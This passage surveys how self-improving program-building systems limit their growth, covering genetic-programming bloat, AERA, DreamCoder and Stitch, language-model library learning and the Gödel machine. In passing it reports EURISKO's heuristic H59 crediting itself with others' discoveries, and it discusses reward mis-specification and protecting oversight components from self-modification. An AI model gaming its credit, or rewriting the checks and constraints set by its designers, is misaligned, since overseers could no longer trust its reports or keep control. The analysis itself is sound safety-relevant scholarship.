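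One explanation for bloat is that useless code protects a program's children. If crossover changes a branch that has no effect, the child works as well as its parent. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* found this explanation incomplete. Its main explanation is that long programs far outnumber short ones with the same fitness, so a search that doesn't favour short programs drifts toward long ones. A later theory is that larger programs have an advantage because crossover keeps producing tiny programs that cannot solve anything.

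Evolved operators can make program growth worse. A single operator in Edmonds's system could contain several substitutions and enlarge a program many times faster than crossover does, which he called "hyper-inflation". He tried capping the depth of programs at 14 levels, but progress stopped as soon as they reached the cap, after about 40 generations.

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon ran two simple benchmarks for up to 600 generations to test a prediction that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Growth reached this rate on continuous problems. Once programs had about a million parts, crossover hardly disrupted them, and the population had in effect converged even though nearly every program was different. A rule against exact copies would not detect this stagnation.

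### The size equation

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, use an equation for how the average size changes from one generation to the next:

expected change in mean size = sum over all sizes of [size × (selection probability − current share)]

The current share is the fraction of programs of a given size, and the selection probability is the chance that a chosen parent has that size. The equation holds for crossover that, on average, removes as much code as it inserts. Crossover then has no direct effect on the expected mean size, which can grow only if selection favours longer programs.

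Suppose 60% of the programs have 10 parts and a fitness of 4, and 40% have 50 parts and a fitness of 6. The mean size is 26. If the chance of selection is proportional to fitness, the short programs have a total weight of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the long ones 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so each size has a selection probability of 50%. The expected change in mean size is 10 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 50 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 4, from 26 to 30. Crossover will produce programs of other sizes, but the expected mean is still 30.

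Parsimony pressure reduces this growth by subtracting *c* times a program's size from its fitness, where *c* is a constant. The system uses the reduced score only to choose parents, and uses the original score to check whether a program is a solution.

| *c* | Reduced fitness, short | Reduced fitness, long | Expected mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 28.7 |
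| 0.05 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |

If *c* is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, evolution produces tiny programs that do nothing useful. The right value depends on the problem and changes during a run. Poli and McPhee calculate it afresh in every generation:

*c* = covariance of size and fitness ÷ variance of size

The rule follows from the size equation. When selection is proportional to fitness, the expected change in mean size equals the covariance of size and fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example, the change is 19.2 ÷ 4.8 = 4, as before. The penalty lowers the covariance by *c* times the variance of size, so growth stops when *c* times the variance equals the original covariance. The variance is 384, so *c* = 19.2 ÷ 384 = 0.05.

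In experiments, the method tightly controlled average program size. It could also make the average follow a target that rose and fell, so a system can allow growth when it needs room for new code.

### What a size penalty removes

At *c* = 0.05, the long programs in the example lose their whole advantage, although they are 50% fitter. The rule treats useful and useless code alike. If the extra 40 parts are padding that happened to come with a good program, little is lost. But if they contain a routine that the short programs lack, selection no longer helps it spread, and works against it at *c* = 0.10.

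Autoconstructive programs are especially vulnerable to a size penalty, because the code that builds children may contribute nothing to the program's own score. Suppose two programs both have a fitness of 5. One has 20 parts, and the other has 40, including 20 that produce better-varied children. With a penalty *c* of 0.05 per part, their scores fall to 4 and 3, so the smaller program is a third more likely to become a parent. The benefit of the extra code would appear only in later generations, and the penalized score does not include it.

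In the successful AutoDoG run, the winning lineage split in two around generation 140. One branch kept genomes of about 100 genes, while the other slowly grew to nearly 200 and produced the solution. Spector and colleagues think that some of the small increases in size brought small improvements. A penalty that held the average genome size at 100 genes would have worked against the larger branch, although nobody tested whether the solution would still have appeared.

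Removing code is safer after the search has finished. A short program can simplify Push code by trying deletions and keeping each one that leaves the answers unchanged. This works for a finished solution, but if the program checks only the answers, it will also delete the code for making children.

Other methods are more selective or avoid the penalty. *Handling Bloat in GP* describes operator equalisation, which has allowed successful searches without code growth. DreamCoder, a later system, judges a routine by how much it shortens other programs. *Knowledge-Driven Program Synthesis via Adaptive Replacement Mutation and Auto-constructed Subprogram Archives* (2022) adds automatically built archives of program parts to genetic programming. AutoDoG builds each generation from the one before, so a useful piece of code that disappears from the population can return only if evolution happens to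 recreate it.

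## AERA and other designs that limit growth from the start

In EURISKO, PRODIGY and genetic programming, researchers mostly devised limits on growth after problems appeared. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, was designed from the start on the assumption that a system never has enough time, memory or knowledge. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the design, which came from Reykjavik University and several European partners. An AERA system constantly adds and deletes very small programs, keeping each one only while its predictions are reliable enough.

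### What the programmers write

Yudkowsky uses "seed" to mean the whole AI, which then rewrites its own source code. In AERA, the seed is only the starting material, and the human-written program that runs it, called the executive, does not change.

The seed contains drives, which are top-level goals such as "keep operating successfully". Sensors cannot directly detect whether such a goal has been met, so programmers also write models that link each drive to something observable. In the interview task described below, the drive to please the interviewer counted as satisfied when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. The rest of the seed consisted of four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), categories of sensory data such as colour and speech, and a few models of what the commands do.

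OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the seed a "tiny amount of bootstrap code". The papers about the interview list the seed's contents but give no count of lines or models. The FAQ's description also leaves out a good deal of ready-made software, such as the commercial speech recognizer that turned sound into words before AERA received them.

### How AERA builds a model

AERA's operators are called models. Each has a left pattern, a right pattern and equations that connect them. Suppose the left pattern is a command to move the hand by *d* from position *x*, and the right pattern is the hand at *x* + *d*. If the hand is at 20, running the model forwards predicts that a command to move by 30 will bring it to 50. Running it backwards from the goal of having the hand at 50 gives the command to move by 30.

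AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when a goal comes true that no model had predicted. Every prediction or goal starts a small program that collects inputs until the deadline. In either case, this program sets aside the inputs that existing models already use and tries to make a model from each of the others. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for linear equations that connect the model's two sides. If it cannot account for a value, it tries an older input and builds a second model to supply what is missing.

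At this stage, the only evidence that one event caused another is that it came first. Nivel and colleagues describe the process as much closer to guessing than to proving, and they expect many of the models to be irrelevant or wrong.

One limit on AERA's growth applies before any pruning. AERA prioritizes building models for a class of predictions according to how far its success rate for that class has fallen below its previous best. If it once got 90% right and now gets 70%, the 20-point gap gives the work some priority. If the gap is within a set tolerance, the priority is zero. In familiar surroundings, AERA therefore largely stops making models to explain failed predictions.

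### Models that refer to other models

Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records the model, its input and its output. AERA treats this record as another observation, so one model's patterns can include another model's activity. Some of these models predict what follows when another model runs. Others represent conditions under which another model will succeed or fail. The executive lets a model run only if the strongest reason in favour outweighs the strongest reason against.

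Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system that wants to take a bus to the university. It starts with a model on which any bus will do, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. Two yellow buses on line 19 get there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 do not. From these four cases AERA builds seven new models:

- Four record the individual buses exactly, two as successes and two as failures.
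- One generalizes the successes to any yellow bus on line 19.
- One generalizes the failures to any yellow bus.
- One stops the general rule about failures from applying to line 19.

If licence plates turn out not to matter, the four exact records do worse than the general models, and AERA eventually discards them. It may also learn a new model that ignores the plate and needs less computation than the models it replaces. The stock grows quickly at first, then shrinks if AERA observes enough buses to determine that plates don't matter.

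### Phasing out and deletion

AERA scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions ÷ (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers the scores of models with little experience. A model that has been right one time out of one scores 0.5, and one that has been right nine times out of nine scores 0.9. When several models work in a chain, AERA multiplies their scores, so a chain of four models at 0.9 has a likelihood of about 0.66. Long chains of uncertain models therefore tend to get little computing time.

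AERA phases out a model when its reliability falls below a first threshold. The model still makes predictions, and AERA keeps checking whether they come true, but regular models cannot use them. AERA restores the model to normal service if its reliability recovers, and deletes it if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold. This trial period, which PRODIGY's filter lacked, protects a model that is wrong only temporarily.

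A long record can make the score too slow to react. Suppose the first threshold is 0.6 and a model has been right 90 times out of 100 when its surroundings change and it starts to fail every time. It takes 50 failures to bring the score below 0.6. AERA avoids this by scaling records to a fixed number of cases when it decides whether to phase a model out. With the same record scaled to 9 out of 10, five failures are enough.

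A separate process can delete the models that have gone unused the longest. Nivel and colleagues argue that deletion is always safe, because AERA deletes a model only after the model has caused bad results, and surprises promptly lead it to produce several better candidates. This argument covers unreliable models, but not reliable ones that AERA deletes because it has not used them recently.

Missing dependencies are probably less of a problem in AERA than in an ordinary program, because most AERA models do not call one another by name. One model's output matches another's pattern, so if AERA deletes a model, any other model with a suitable output can take over. The exceptions are models that state conditions for a particular model, which have no use once that model is gone.

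### What "bounded" covers

The most obvious bounds are processor time, memory and the inputs a system can take in. AERA breaks its work into small jobs, each of which applies one program to one input. For a prediction, the priority of the job is:

priority = usefulness of the model to current goals × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input

With values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the priority is 0.36. AERA runs the highest-priority jobs first, recalculates priorities often and eventually cancels jobs that have waited too long to matter.

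AERA's knowledge is limited too, because it observes only part of its surroundings. It therefore treats every fact as true to some degree and for a limited time. The designers' goals and constraints further limit what the system may do.

Finally, AERA can add and delete small models, but it cannot rewrite its executive or the part that manages its motivations, because such a rewrite might remove the designers' constraints. Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code for a similar reason, but only after one heuristic, H59, had started crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Nivel and colleagues contrast their approach, in which AERA makes a small change and observes the result, with the Gödel machine, a proposed system that would have to prove each rewrite beneficial before making it.

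These bounds also limit how recursive the improvement can be. In the terms used for `twice` and `add_three`, AERA's self-building operator is the program that extracts models from surprises, and it is part of the fixed executive. A better stock of models helps this program, because AERA gives priority to building from inputs that its existing models have marked as useful. But the program can't learn, for example, to use anything beyond linear equations unless people extend it.

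AERA's design sets no maximum number of models, and Nivel and colleagues expect a deployed system to have thousands. If jobs start to miss their deadlines, the system can raise both reliability thresholds, start deleting unused models or give some drives lower priority. Models can issue commands to change some of these settings, so AERA can learn to change how strictly it prunes, although it cannot rewrite its motivations.

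### Learning to hold an interview

In the main demonstration, an agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview and then took over either role. The people appeared as avatars in a virtual room, and motion sensors tracked their heads and arms. In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. In the second, they discussed how to recycle objects such as bottles and cans, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The test lengths in the table come from *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a 2014 paper by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues on the same experiments.

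| | Moving objects | Discussing recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Recorded test | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned word order without being given a grammar, pointed at objects when it mentioned them and used "it" correctly for the object under discussion. The researchers checked the videos for mistakes and used a statistical method to compare the timing of speech and gestures with that of the human pair. S1 could also handle at least one new situation. It had seen the interviewer interrupt near the end of the allotted time, but had never seen long answers to the first questions. When a person deliberately gave such answers, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

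This was impressive for 2013. Language models have since made fluent conversation routine, but they learn from vastly more text. The test was narrow, however. S1 watched two of its developers, was tested with the same people, and kept watching until its predictions were accurate. The conversations it learned from contained almost no incorrect language, and according to the 2014 paper, such errors would have pushed the training time well above 20 hours.

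The experiments provide even less evidence about growth. Neither paper reports how many models S1 built, kept or deleted, or compares S1 with a version that never deleted any. Nivel and colleagues say the controls for overload worked, but S1 did not use them. The second task took 480 times as much observation as the first. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the sentences, but without the number of models, nobody can tell whether a growing stock of models also slowed the learning.

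### What the project has shown since

In 2013 Nivel and colleagues wrote that claiming bounded self-improvement in general would require evidence that the system scales, and that it was too early to judge. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still describes the system as under development, but also calls it the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement. *Frequently Asked Questions* says more cautiously that many of the engineering problems are "only partially solved".

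OpenAERA's *Publications* lists later work, up to 2023, on cumulative learning, the transfer of knowledge between tasks, causal reasoning and agents that explain themselves. In its evaluation and demonstration section, the newest titles that describe something AERA learned are the 2014 papers on the interview. Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, still treats deletion as part of learning and argues that a system must itself guide how its knowledge is created, unified and deleted.

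The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) maintains an open-source version of AERA. Its listed functions include testing and reactivating models that AERA has phased out, and keeping deleted models on record so that AERA does not create them again. The earlier systems did not use archives for this second purpose. Without this record, a system that learns from surprises could create the same bad model every time the same surprise occurred.

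Other functions on the list are not marked as complete. They include resolving contradictory predictions and learning from the unexpected achievement of a positive goal, one of the 2013 design's two triggers for learning.

### Charging for growth

AERA makes its models compete for computing time, but keeping a model does not directly use up a budget. Another kind of design adds such a budget. The agent consists of modules and can change its structure only by spawning a new module, merging modules or forgetting one. Spawning and running modules use up the budget, while merging and forgetting free some of it. A separate auditor, which the agent cannot modify, checks each change against fixed rules and records it in a permanent log. So far the design exists only on paper, and no one has shown that it works.

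Suppose the agent receives 100 units an hour, each module uses 4 units an hour to run, and spawning a module takes 20. With 20 modules, the agent has 20 units left each hour, enough to spawn one more. With 25, it has nothing left and cannot grow. If it then merges two modules into one that also uses 4 units an hour, it saves 4 units an hour and can spawn a new module after five hours.

The budget sets a firm limit on growth, but its effect depends on what it measures. If every module counts equally against the budget, the agent can merge everything into a few enormous modules and stay within the limit while becoming harder to inspect. To prevent this, the amount each module counts would have to reflect its size and the computation it uses.

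A log can restore a forgotten module only if it stores the module or points to a copy. The proposal leaves open whether forgetting should be reversible and whether a merge may lose information.

### Goertzel's staged loop

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes limiting a system's rate of change instead of its size. He had met people at a conference who were asking teams of AI agents to turn a pile of research papers into one general AI. He expects this to fail because each component needs a lot of adjustment to work in practice, and adjusting dozens at once is intractable.

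His alternative starts with OmegaClaw, a system of agents that combines language models with a structured store of knowledge. The agents measure the system's performance, add one new mechanism, such as a method of reasoning, and tune it. They then compare the new version with its parent under the same conditions and promote, park or reject the mechanism. A new mechanism can first run alongside the existing one without controlling anything, much like a phased-out model in AERA.

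The candidates may themselves be able to grow. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a design intended for the same family of systems, has rules that rewrite other rules, including some that could find and simplify overly complex parts of the system. The paper compares this with how AERA treats its own models as something to improve. If the loop adopted such a mechanism, one approved addition could produce thousands of operators that nobody had approved individually.

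Goertzel also considers the objection that intelligence may emerge only when many parts work together, so that 20 mechanisms achieve something that no 19 of them can. He replies that any worthwhile mechanism should improve at least some measurements by itself. That seems plausible for most mechanisms but not certain for all, and one that helps only in combination could fail its test. Parking such a mechanism keeps it available for another try. The plan also calls for testing combinations, but testing every combination of three mechanisms requires eight versions of the system, and 20 mechanisms would require over a million.

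The evaluator in this plan is a large set of tests covering learning, transfer, cost and other qualities. The weakest areas count for at least as much as the average, so a mechanism cannot pass by improving one skill at the expense of another. Some tests stay hidden until the code is final. The designers would also run deliberately bad agents through the tests, such as one that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result, to check that they score badly.

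Goertzel's team was already using preliminary versions of the loop when he described it, but the set of tests did not yet exist, so the loop lacked the measured baseline it depends on. Goertzel hypothesizes that each round will make the next one easier, but says this "remains to be demonstrated".

### Whether a resource limit keeps growth stable

A resource limit prevents the simplest form of instability, in which a system slows down as its stock of models grows. Suppose AERA can run 1,000 jobs a second and its models generate 800. If the stock doubles and generates 1,600, AERA delays or cancels 600 of them. It still responds on time, but without the results of more than a third of its jobs. Whether that matters depends on how well it chooses which jobs to drop.

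Under heavy load, the choice can become less reliable. When a prediction reaches its deadline, AERA checks whether it has found any evidence that the prediction came true. This check always runs on time, but the jobs that gather the evidence compete with all the others for computing time, and AERA may have cancelled them. If it finds no evidence either way, it records a failure. Nivel and colleagues recognize that AERA may have missed the evidence, and AERA takes account of this when it records that the event did not happen. But the failure still counts against the model, so a shortage of computing time can make a correct model look unreliable.

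The remedies for overload could then make this worse. If the system raises its thresholds to reduce the load, it first deletes the models that were barely above the old ones, including good models whose evidence it missed. The stock shrinks and the system speeds up, so growth is under control by those measures, even though the system has lost good models.

Competition also favours models that are already useful. AERA gives low priority to inputs that match no existing model and considers them only if it has resources to spare. An overloaded system is therefore least likely to learn about anything new, even when something new caused the overload. A budget for modules has the same weakness, because it counts a module's resource use from the start, even if the module would become useful only after others exist.

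Limiting a system's resources, however strictly, does not correct a bad measure of success. S1 had to please an interviewer, and it took a "thank you" or another question as evidence that it had. If rudeness had produced more questions, models that made S1 rude would have received more of the limited computing time.

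## DreamCoder: a library kept small by compression

DreamCoder, a program developed mainly at MIT, limits what it stores, whereas AERA limits how much work it does at once. DreamCoder adds a function to its library of operators only if doing so shortens the combined length of the library and all the solutions written with it. Researchers call this approach library learning because the system builds its library from problems it has already solved. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system, and their 2021 conference paper of the same name added further comparisons.

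### Solving, sharing and dreaming

DreamCoder starts with a basic programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks. Each task gives a few examples of what a program should do, such as turning [1 2 3] into [2 4 6]. The system then cycles through one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from a task's examples which functions the solution is likely to use, and DreamCoder tries the most probable programs first. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.

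In the first sleep phase, DreamCoder looks for code that the solutions share and turns it into a new function. The shared code may be hard to see. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number have few matching pieces in the basic language. If the operation on each number becomes an input, the rest of the code is identical. That common part is `map`, a standard function that applies any function to every item in a list. DreamCoder finds it by rewriting each program into equivalent forms, about 10¹⁴ in this case, which it stores in a graph of about a million nodes.

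The second sleep phase trains the neural network, half on tasks that DreamCoder has already solved and half on "dreams". DreamCoder makes dreams by running random programs built from the library and treating the results as new tasks. A richer library produces more realistic dreams, which make the network better at finding solutions, and DreamCoder builds its next library functions from the new solutions.

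This makes DreamCoder partly recursive. The library can also contain self-building operators, such as `map`, which turns a function for one number into a function for a whole list. But DreamCoder does not change the procedure that rewrites programs and scores new functions, which the researchers wrote.

### From filter to sort

On 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps only the items that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on.

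The sorting program needs only five function calls, compared with 32 when written out in the basic language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder found the short version in less than ten minutes.

Each function in the chain had to be useful before the next one existed. DreamCoder added the function for the largest number because it shortened solutions the system already had, not in preparation for sorting. The tasks therefore need to range from easy to hard and share building blocks. Ellis and colleagues note that easy list problems would not prepare the system for hard problems about graphs.

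### The description-length rule

The description length of a program is the number of symbols needed to write it down. DreamCoder tries to minimise:

total length = length of the library + length of all solutions written with the library

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same method to the meanings of events, gives this in symbols as

MDL = *L*(Library) + Σᵢ *L*(Programᵢ | Library)

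where MDL stands for minimum description length. A call to a library function counts as one symbol, however long the function's definition is.

Suppose a fragment of 10 symbols appears in six programs. Writing it out each time takes 60 symbols. If the system names it, the definition takes 10 symbols and the six calls take 6, for a total of 16. If only one program uses the fragment, it takes 10 symbols written out and 11 when named, so the system does not name it.

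| Length of fragment | Uses | Written out | Named | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 16 | Add |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 12 | Add |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | No gain |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | Reject |

Naming a fragment of *n* symbols that appears *k* times saves space if (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) is greater than 1. Almost any fragment that appears twice qualifies, as long as the copies are identical.

If the copies differ, each call also has to supply the parts that vary, which reduces the saving. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of three short programs that all contain the pattern 3 + (*a* × *b*) with different values of *a* and *b*. Naming the pattern shortens the programs from a combined 25 symbols to 19, but the definition takes 5, so the net saving is one symbol.

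DreamCoder's actual score uses probabilities instead of a plain count, so it penalizes a call to a common function less than a call to a rare one. DreamCoder adds the function that improves the score most and repeats this until no addition helps. The library's size therefore depends on how much the solutions have in common and has no fixed maximum. In the list-processing experiment, DreamCoder added about 20 functions.

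The same calculation could prune a library. Suppose a newer function has replaced an older one in every program but one. Copying the older function's 10 symbols into that program and deleting its definition saves one symbol. This also avoids a broken dependency, because the program now contains the code it needs. If the code of `sort_up` had been copied into `smallest`, `smallest` would have kept working after `sort_up` was removed.

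### What the library and the network each add

Like macros, library functions shorten solutions but add options at every step. DreamCoder's network offsets this drawback by steering the search toward a few likely functions.

To test this, Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with one version that could not add functions and another that had no network. In two domains, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all new tasks, while neither reduced version solved more than 60%. In all six domains tested, the full system did at least as well as the best alternative. The alternatives included versions that stored every complete solution as a new function, so the gain did not come from memorising solutions.

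Learning also helped with 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. Afterwards it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's more generous limits it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder learned one library for all of them.

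DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers of functions built on other functions, with a correlation of 0.79. The number of functions was less strongly correlated with the tasks solved. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and a way to write recursive programs. It solved all 20 beginners' programming exercises with a library of 11 functions. Its predecessor, EC², which finds shared code by a simpler method, built a larger but less general library of 14 functions and failed the harder exercises.

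This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. The advantage over EC² was much smaller on a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. DreamCoder solved 84.3% of them on average, compared with 81.1% for EC².

### Stitch and the speed of compression

Much of the computation goes into rewriting the programs, because the number of equivalent forms grows exponentially with the amount of rewriting. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even the single best function to add to the library is NP-complete in a simplified setting, so no known method is fast in every case.

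Stitch, a program that Bowers and colleagues developed, is usually fast because it can rule out most candidates early. It starts with an unfinished pattern such as 3 + ?, finds every place where the pattern fits, and then fills in the gap in different ways. Filling a gap never adds places where the pattern fits, so no finished version can save more than the total amount of code at those places. If the best function so far saves 44 symbols, and an unfinished pattern fits three places with 12 symbols each, no version of that pattern can save more than 36, and Stitch discards them all at once.

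On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch found each function in tens of milliseconds. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, although DreamCoder ran on eight processors and Stitch ran on one. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs about as well as DreamCoder's, and often better.

Bowers and colleagues also tested eight larger collections of 250 programs each. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds on average to learn up to ten functions, which made programs it had not seen 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. DreamCoder found no functions in these collections, even with hours of computing and 256 GB of memory. These experiments measured compression, but a system that uses Stitch still has to search for solutions to new problems.

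Stitch is weaker at finding functions that take other functions as input, which include the self-building operators. A prototype found only three of five standard functions of this kind, missing `filter` and `unfold`. It found all five in 51 minutes when combined with one step of DreamCoder's rewriting and its scoring method. DreamCoder alone took 63 hours.

### Libraries that went unused

Language models can write useful functions directly, without searching through combinations of symbols, so researchers began asking them to build libraries. Several of these systems scored higher than the same models without a library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two of these systems used what they had stored.

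The first, LEGO-Prover, writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas for use in later ones. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but the model was given only 1,233 of them in its successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. The second, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer maths questions. After 3,201 questions it had 15 functions. A function helped with another correct answer in only three cases, and each time it was either the test for prime numbers or the test for perfect squares.

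Preventing reuse did little harm. On a sample of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer when it could not share lemmas between problems. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested.

The higher scores seem to have come from extra computation. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found that an attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler system with GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover had no clear advantage. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) also equalized computation for TroVE and a model without a library. In the original comparison, the model without a library scored 12% and TroVE scored 20%. With the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, the model without a library scored 24%. TroVE scored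 25%, and only after the researchers fixed an error that had been lowering its score.

LEGO-Prover had argued that its lemmas also help as examples for the model to adapt. The 2025 study looked for partial copies and found that proofs did borrow from the lemmas supplied to the model, but saw no sign that the same lemma helped with several problems.

A description-length rule would have rejected nearly all of these lemmas, since naming something used only once makes the total description longer. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend using symbolic programs that are known to work to find shared code, or training language models with a reward for compression. They also acknowledged in 2024 that the tests may have offered little to reuse. The maths questions were varied, and Python's standard libraries already covered much of what the questions had in common.

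### Newer libraries with more reuse

The closest thing to a reply is *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adapts DreamCoder's cycle to formal proofs. One of its authors, Xujie Si, is also one of the critics and co-wrote both papers on LEGO-Prover. In the wake phase, a language model tries to prove theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller statements. In the sleep phase, the system groups similar statements, asks the model for more general lemmas that cover each group, and adds the ones it can prove. It removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the lemmas it has used least. This keeps each library below 100 lemmas.

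The table shows how many of 154 inequality problems DreamProver solved with GPT-5.3-Codex when the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| Library built in a single pass | 76 |
| Single pass, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| Single pass, with a search for relevant lemmas, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

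The version without grouping produced an oversized library in which useful lemmas were hard to find, and it did slightly worse than a version with no library. This is good evidence that a library can help a language model if it stays small and general.

The evidence of reuse is weaker than it first appears. Across three areas of mathematics, an average of 58% of the lemmas were useful on test problems, and they contributed to 71% of the theorems proved. But Zhang and colleagues count a lemma as reused if it helps with even one test problem, because it came from a separate set of training problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues required it to appear in at least two solutions. In inequalities, 35 lemmas were used 93 times, which is clearly reuse by either standard. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used only 37 times, and in combinatorics, 19 were used 23 times, so most of the lemmas that helped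 in these two areas did so just once. DreamProver also used 48% fewer output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per test problem than the best earlier system of its kind, but that figure does not appear to include the tokens used to build the library.

Results in robotics are similarly mixed. In *SEAR* (2026), language models wrote programs to control simulated robots and saved parts of those programs as skills. On one series of tasks, Anthropic's Opus model reused 202 different skills 660 times. But a tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68% of all uses, and most of the skills in the libraries were never used. Separate runs also produced the same skills under different names.

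The robot libraries helped mainly where a model often failed. On one set of tasks, the two weakest models gained 33 and 39 percentage points where they had been failing more than half the time, but only 2 and 4 points where they were already succeeding. The library lowered Kimi-K3's success rate by 26 points during the first seven steps of the series, so an evaluator that judged the library then would have discarded it, but from step 28 onward it raised the success rate by 24 to 35 points.

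### What compression misses

DreamCoder and Stitch score a function by how much it would have shortened past solutions, but its value depends on future tasks. Suppose a 10-symbol fragment has appeared once. Naming it adds one symbol to the total length now, and each later use saves nine. It is therefore worth naming if the expected number of later uses is more than one-ninth, but the rule based on past uses rejects it.

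People seem to consider future use when they decide what to save. Hernandez Cano and colleagues had 60 people build geometric patterns on a grid and save any parts they wanted to reuse. In one of the two experiments, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. People's choices fitted the theory that they were anticipating later patterns. Neither methods that compressed only past solutions nor a language model (GPT-5.2) chose in the same way.

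DreamCoder and Stitch drop any function that helps with only one task, to avoid fitting the library too closely to individual problems. This rule can exclude functions that are rarely used but vital. A robot's emergency stop, for example, might appear in only one program and matter more than everything else in the library. Its code would remain in that program, but the system could not call it by name from anywhere else and might have to discover it again. If the procedure has ten steps and there are 20 functions to choose from at each, a blind search could cover about 10 trillion sequences. Designers could exempt vital functions from the rule, but they would have to know which ones those are.

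Description length also ignores running time, which Minton's utility formula for PRODIGY measured directly. DreamCoder's sorting program is short, but it goes through the list again for every position. Sorting 1,000 numbers this way takes at least a million steps, while a standard sorting method needs about 10,000 comparisons.

Safety checks make programs longer too. Suppose one program deletes old files and another confirms that a backup exists before deleting them. If no example includes a missing backup, both programs pass, and DreamCoder's search favors the shorter one. Rewriting the code would not restore the check, because DreamCoder considers only rewrites that behave the same way. If the unsafe code became a library function, every program that called it would have the same flaw. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that running code written by a language model is itself a security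 risk. They ran TroVE in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and recommend at least sandboxing and monitoring for any system that improves itself by writing code.

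## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code

DreamCoder builds its library with a fixed procedure that people wrote. Some other systems can edit their own code, including the code that does the editing. The Gödel machine, an early design, must prove that a change is useful before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, tests each change instead. Test results don't always predict which versions will matter later, so the agent stores every version of itself that can still edit code.

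### Changing only what the machine can prove

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. One of its two initial routines works on the machine's task, and the other searches for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the machine's utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The utility function also accounts for the computation the machine uses, including the computation used to search for proofs.

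The Gödel machine rewrites its code once it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite would save 10 hours but rule out a better one that would save 15 and take another hour to find. Waiting gains 14 hours, so making the first rewrite now is not better, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it is. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, relative to what the machine can prove.

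Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But engineers routinely improve software by trying changes and measuring the results.

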